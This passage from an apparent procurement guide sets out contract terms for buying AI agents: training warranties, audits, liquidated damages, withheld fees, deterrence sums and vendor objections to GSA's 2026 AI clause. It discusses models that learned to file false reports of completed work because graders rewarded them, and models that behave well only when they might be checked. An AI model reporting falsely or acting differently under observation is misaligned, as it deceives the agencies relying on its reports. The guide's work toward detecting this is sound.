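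The fixed prompts in paragraph 6 are for a model that runs on the developer's servers, where the agency cannot check the hash. Running the model on a different type of chip can shift the probabilities slightly, so the parties should measure the normal variation before they set the range. A shift outside that range suggests that somebody changed the model, which is one of the few facts about training a customer can detect from outside.

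Checking 3,000 logs at five minutes each takes 250 hours, or $37,500 at a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour. Checking the 1,000 real jobs takes another 83 hours, or $12,500, each time. The agency's staff can do this work because the logs contain none of the developer's secrets, and the staff know better than an assessor what a finished benefits case looks like. If there is a trigger, the assessor would need about 50 hours to read the 200 episodes at 15 minutes each.

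A developer that refuses routine audits may accept this clause, since its records stay closed as long as the agent does well. The agency gives up a lot, because the records would also stay closed if the model had learned to behave well whenever someone might check. An agency with the bargaining power should keep the routine audit too. The parties can then agree that a trigger counts as written evidence of a breach, which under the audit clause allows a further audit on two working days' notice.

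## Remedies, price and fallback terms

Suppose the assessor tests Model 1 and finds that 7 of 200 sampled graders scored false reports of completed work above truthful ones, when the limit was four. The agency's staff have already used the model for two months. The vendor has breached its warranty, and the agency has to decide what to ask for.

### Why the usual cure fails

When ordinary software doesn't meet its specification, the vendor fixes it. The standard federal terms for commercial purchases, FAR clause 52.212-4, let an agency demand repair or replacement at no extra charge, and seek a lower price if neither is possible.

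The developer can repair a faulty grader in an afternoon, but the model has already learned from its scores. To undo the effect, the developer would have to return to a version saved before the fault and repeat the training from there. If the developer saved 20 versions at even intervals and the faulty grader came into use just after the twelfth, it would have to repeat the last 40% of the run. If the full run cost $50 million, repeating that part would cost $20 million, twice what the agency pays in a year.

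Training the faulty model further would be cheaper, but, as with honesty training, it is hard to test whether this removed the habit or hid it. The warranty also stays false whatever the developer does next, because it describes past training.

Damages are also hard to establish. Courts usually try to put the buyer where it would have been if the vendor had kept its promise, so the agency would need to know what the same model would be worth with sound graders, and nobody sells that model. Suppose the faulty graders raised the yearly chance of a $5 million incident from 2% to 4%. The agency's expected loss would rise by $100,000 a year, but it could not prove either percentage. If an incident happened, the vendor could reply that half of such incidents would have happened anyway, and a civil court usually requires proof that the breach more likely than not caused the loss.

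### Substitutes for a cure

The parties can fix a sum in advance, which lawyers call liquidated damages. US courts generally enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if its purpose is to punish. A training clause easily meets the condition about proof. For the amount, the agency can add up what it would cost to replace a badly trained model:

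| Cost to the agency | Invented amount |
|---|---|
| Paying a second vendor for three months while both agents run | $2.5 million |
| Checking one in five of the agent's 200,000 yearly jobs, at five minutes each | $0.5 million |
| Buying and connecting the replacement | $0.7 million |
| Another audit | $0.3 million |
| Total | $4 million |

The parties should attach this calculation to the contract as evidence that the figure is an estimate. They should also set smaller sums for smaller breaches, since a $4 million charge for a late form looks like punishment. Vendors' standard terms often limit their total liability to a year's fees, so the contract should exempt these payments from the limit. A federal agency needs its lawyer's advice before using agreed damages, because federal purchasing rules have traditionally provided for them where a contractor is late.

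Holding back part of the price gives the agency money it doesn't have to sue for. If it withholds 15% of a year's $10 million until the assessor reports, it holds $1.5 million. This costs a compliant vendor little, since a three-month wait for $1.5 million at 8% interest comes to $30,000. Federal agencies must normally pay promptly once they accept a delivery, so a federal contract should make the assessor's report a condition of acceptance. After the report, the agency should keep withholding the money only if an answer is "no". The assessor will almost always answer "not determinable" on whether Schedule 3 is complete, so an honest vendor would otherwise rarely receive the withheld money. An engineer may also report a breach in year three, so the agency should hold back a smaller part of the price until a year after the contract ends.

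Suspension is the fastest remedy because a right to suspend at any time, like GSA's, doesn't require the agency to prove a loss or even a breach. The contract should also stop the fees, about $27,400 a day, during any suspension that is the vendor's fault. The agency loses the agent's work in the meantime, but it can suspend only the riskier permissions, for example by letting the agent read benefit records but not change them.

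A corrected successor is the closest thing to a cure. The developer will probably train another model anyway, and building sound graders into that run costs much less than repeating the old one. The successor should not start from the faulty model's weights or be trained to imitate its output, since either could pass on the faulty behavior. Some vendors will be unable to promise not to train on the faulty model's output, because developers train new models on transcripts from older ones. They can at least disclose this in Schedule 3.

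If the agency has lost confidence in the vendor, it can terminate. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) reports that under GSA's March draft, a contractor whose failure to comply led to termination could have to bear "reasonable decommissioning costs". GSA added a cap in June, and the final clause sets it at 25% of the affected order, FedScoop reports. For a three-year purchase at $10 million a year, the cap is $7.5 million if the agency places one order, or $2.5 million for each order if it orders annually, so an agency should consider the cap before splitting a purchase. The cap applies to the cost of shutting the system down, which is a separate loss from having paid for a badly trained model.

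The agency will need help leaving the contract. Legal 500 lists data portability and exit planning among the final clause's subjects. According to MeriTalk, the clause also requires contractors to delete government data when the contract ends unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. An agency in a dispute should direct the contractor to keep the data, or at least export the agent's logs before they are deleted, because they may be its only evidence of false reports. It should also compare the replacement model's hash with the old one, because a few developers supply most of the market and a new vendor may be reselling the same weights.

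### The deterrence sum

An agency may also want the penalty to deter breaches. Suppose skipping a required practice saves the developer $20 million, and assessors discover such a breach half the time. A developer that considers only money will skip the practice unless the penalty exceeds $40 million, which is the saving divided by the chance of discovery.

The agency can't reach that figure alone. Refunding the whole $30 million contract would cost the developer $15 million on average, leaving it $5 million ahead. Decommissioning payments, capped at $7.5 million, would cost it at most $3.75 million on average, and only if the agency terminated for cause every time. A court would also probably treat an agreed payment of $40 million on a $30 million contract as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

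But other customers bought the same weights, trained with the same graders. If ten buyers can each recover $4 million from one finding, the total is $40 million. The developer breaks even at that total and would lose money on the breach if an eleventh buyer also recovered. Each buyer still claims only 13% of a $30 million price and can defend that amount as an estimate of its own loss.

Most of those buyers will have no audit of their own, so the vendor has to agree that a finding for one customer counts for the others. The buyers need the same wording in their training clauses, and the hash shows that they have the same model. They can learn of the finding from the assessor's public report, since the developer is not allowed to remove answers from it. Buyers that negotiate terms together should check competition law first, or buy through a shared contract such as the ones GSA runs.

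A better chance of discovery reduces the payment each buyer needs:

| Chance that someone discovers the breach | Total penalty needed to offset a $20 million saving | Share for each of ten buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $22.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 75% | $26.7 million | $2.7 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $4 million |
| 25% | $80 million | $8 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 million |

If two of the ten buyers commission separate audits, each with a 50% chance of finding the breach, there is a 75% chance that at least one will find it. This assumes the audits are independent, but they wouldn't be entirely, because a developer that hides a training run from one assessor will hide it from the other.

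The sum leaves out reputation and later sales, which could matter more than any payment. If a developer earns $2 billion a year from companies and governments, and a published finding drives away 2% of that business for a year, it loses $40 million in revenue. This threat puts pressure on the developer only if the finding becomes public and customers care about it, so a buyer that settles a claim in secret removes that pressure for other buyers too.

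It also assumes that the developer breaks the clause on purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI exposed reasoning to graders by accident, so it is more useful to ask whether a penalty would make a developer pay for better checks. Redwood Research guesses that such checks would take a couple of weeks' work, which would cost about $12,000. If a breach would occur one time in five without the checks, and assessors would discover half of the breaches, any penalty above $120,000 makes the checks worthwhile. That is 0.4% of the agency's contract. One buyer can easily deter this kind of carelessness, though not a $20 million fraud.

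Very large penalties can also discourage disclosure. Both companies published their own mistakes, but a developer that expected each disclosure to cost it $40 million would have a good reason not to look for any. The agreed sum should therefore fall if the vendor reports the breach first.

### A remedies clause

> 1. If the assessor answers "no" for a training clause, or the vendor or developer admits a breach, the vendor will pay the sum listed for that clause in Schedule 11. Schedule 11 shows how the parties estimated each sum. These payments are outside any limit on the vendor's liability.
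> 2. The sum falls by half if the vendor reported the breach within 14 days after the vendor or developer learned of it, and before the assessor asked for the relevant records.
> 3. The buyer may keep 15% of each year's fees until the assessor reports on the model in use. The buyer will then release two thirds of that money, unless an answer is "no", and the rest one year after this contract ends.
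> 4. The buyer may suspend all or part of its use of a Covered Model at any time. Fees for the suspended part stop if the assessor has answered "no" or a trigger has occurred.
> 5. Within 30 days after a "no", the vendor will offer a date, at most nine months away, for a compliant successor. The developer will not train that successor from the weights of the model in breach.
> 6. If the vendor misses that date, or the buyer does not want to wait, the buyer may terminate. The vendor will refund fees for unused time, keep the model available for up to 120 days, and export the buyer's data, logs, prompts and settings in a form that another vendor can use.
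> 7. A "no" given for another customer counts under this contract if it comes from an assessor listed in Schedule 8 and concerns a model with the same hash, under a training clause with the same wording.
> 8. The vendor may ask an arbitrator to review a "no" within 30 days. The buyer may suspend use in the meantime.

If another company trained the model, the vendor may pay while the developer keeps the saving. The agency should also ask the developer to sign its own promise containing paragraph 1.

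### What the terms add to the price

Even a careful vendor will charge for this clause, because it can fail a sampling check by chance. With 20 bad graders among 2,000, a vendor fails the false-report check about 4% of the time. At $4 million a failure, the expected loss is $160,000 per model, or $480,000 for three. Adding the $900,000 audit budget brings the cost of assurance to $1.38 million, or 4.6% of the contract.

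If the agency thinks each model has a 20% chance of a breach, and the assessor finds half of the breaches, it can expect to recover $1.2 million in damages, slightly less than the audits cost. Whether the audits are worthwhile therefore depends on the breaches they prevent and the models they lead the agency to refuse.

Vague terms raise prices. The Association for Competitive Technology warned GSA that contractors would charge more to cover possible termination under tests they could not see. The association represents small technology companies that would like easier terms, but its reasoning is sound, since a vendor can work out how much to charge for a 4% chance of paying $4 million but not for the risk of failing an undefined standard.

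The agency can ask bidders for two prices, one with the remedies and one without. Suppose a vendor wants $5 million more to accept breach payments, one per model, that could total $12 million. Either it thinks a breach is about 42% likely on each model, or it is charging for something else, such as the risk of a leak. Both possibilities are worth asking about before signing.

### What vendors objected to in 2026

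GSA's consultation is evidence of how vendors respond to such demands, although it asked about data and bias, and nobody had proposed reading graders. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that GSA has no independent authority to make one for the whole government.

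Palantir also called the idea that it should answer for models it doesn't control "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement proposed a safe harbour from liability for contractors that fail to comply because a model provider refuses to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or cooperate. The Association for Competitive Technology added that contractors cannot audit the training decisions behind an open-weight model.

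These companies are right that a reseller can't open the developer's records. But with the proposed safe harbour in a training clause, the developer could refuse every request and the vendor would owe nothing, so the agency would have paid for a warranty that nobody had to honour. It makes more sense to limit what the vendor promises. A vendor that doesn't know how a developer built its graders can write "unknown" in the schedule and charge less. If it signs a definite statement, it should be liable for it. GSA responded by narrowing the duties that pass down the supply chain and leaving the main contractor responsible. This partly addressed the complaint by PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, that passing duties down to open-weight developers was unworkable.

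The Coalition also objected that GSA's clause took precedence over every commercial term, including agreements that contractors had negotiated with model providers. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) finds that the final clause still overrides contractors' commercial agreements, although under its new wording it supplements the standard federal terms and does not replace them. Palantir objected that GSA's demands are "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices" in the AI market.

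Custom is a weak argument against training clauses because ordinary AI contracts contain few terms about training to override. The real conflicts are with confidentiality terms and limits on liability, which the parties can resolve by addressing those terms explicitly. The Coalition's argument about the supply chain is stronger. A clause that overrides the vendor's terms of sale does not change the vendor's separate contract with the developer, so it gives the vendor no new right to information from the developer.

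The Coalition feared for contractors' existing intellectual property. It also pointed out that GSA wanted contractors to certify, within 30 days of award, whether anyone had configured a model to comply with foreign laws or policies, which providers typically don't tell their customers. GSA responded by acknowledging in the final clause that the government gains no ownership of a contractor's existing technology, including its models and scripts. In a training clause, ownership terms like these don't protect trade secrets, because a competitor that reads a grader's prompt learns the secret no matter who owns it. The audit clause's limits on who reads the records protect those secrets better.

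Vendors also want time to fix breaches. GSA's June draft required written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring, but the Association for Competitive Technology complained that it set no minimum period. A cure period suits some training clauses, since a developer may well find a missing log in 30 days, but it can't correct a false warranty about a training run that has already finished.

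According to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, a GSA spokesperson said the agency was using the feedback to "improve commercial workability". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, replied that several areas could still hamper technology companies.

Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts, but GSA has more leverage than most buyers. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), written about the March draft, explains that companies on GSA's shared contracts get 60 days to accept a change, and that GSA can decline to extend the contracts of those that refuse. A buyer with one $30 million purchase can only go to another vendor, which may refuse the same terms.

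### What to accept when the vendor refuses

The agency should decide before negotiations how far it is willing to retreat. The chances below are invented, and the last column repeats the deterrence sum for a $20 million saving:

| Terms | What the agency gives up | Chance that a breach comes to light | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own assessor audits the records | Certainty that the developer hid no run | 50% | $40 million |
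| It receives a report by someone else's assessor | The choice of assessor, questions and samples | 25% | $80 million |
| The vendor discloses facts and warrants them | Any outside check | 10% | $200 million |
| The contract includes the developer's public commitments | Facts about this model's training, and its own definitions | 5% | $400 million |
| It may only test the model's behaviour | Any promise about training | None, since there is no promise to breach | None would help |

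The agency need not make the same concession on every clause. A script can check whether graders received a model's reasoning without showing that reasoning to anyone, so the agency might insist on an audit for the ban on giving graders reasoning and accept disclosure about outcome-based RL.

The developer or another buyer may already have commissioned an assessor's report. If the agency accepts that report, it should ask for the full version and check that it includes the hash of the model the agency is buying. The agency should also get the assessor's written agreement that it may rely on the report, because an assessor normally owes its duties to the client that hired it. The report may not cover the agency's questions. For example, a finding of "no significant concerns" about safety does not establish whether graders rewarded false reports.

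If a contract has only a warranty and disclosure, the agency depends on a company insider to reveal a false statement. The GSA clause relies heavily on similar paperwork for its own duties, since contractors may show compliance through subcontractors' attestations and records of due diligence, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The False Claims Act gives US federal agencies extra protection. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, and an insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Private buyers have no equivalent, so the whistleblower paragraph in the audit clause matters more to them.

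The agency should still insist that the developer keep its training records, even if nobody is allowed to read them yet. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the developer to produce its records, but not ones it has already deleted.

Public commitments are easier to obtain, because a vendor will find it awkward to refuse to sign what the developer tells everyone. OpenAI's policy against grading reasoning is an example. The agency should attach a dated copy, since the developer can edit a web page, and turn the policy into a statement of fact:

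> The vendor warrants that the developer followed the policy in Schedule 12 when it trained each Covered Model, apart from the exceptions listed there.

The wording matters because OpenAI already had its policy when graders received reasoning from several of its models, so a promise that the policy exists would have been true even then. The agency also has to accept the developer's definitions, which may leave out reward code or summaries of reasoning.

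If the vendor will agree only to behavioural tests, the agency learns how the agent acts but almost nothing about its training. The agency should then stop paying for assurance about training and protect itself in other ways. It can buy one year with two options to renew, which commits $10 million instead of $30 million, and keep the right to suspend or end the contract without giving a reason. It can also require a staff member to approve every change the agent makes to a benefit record.
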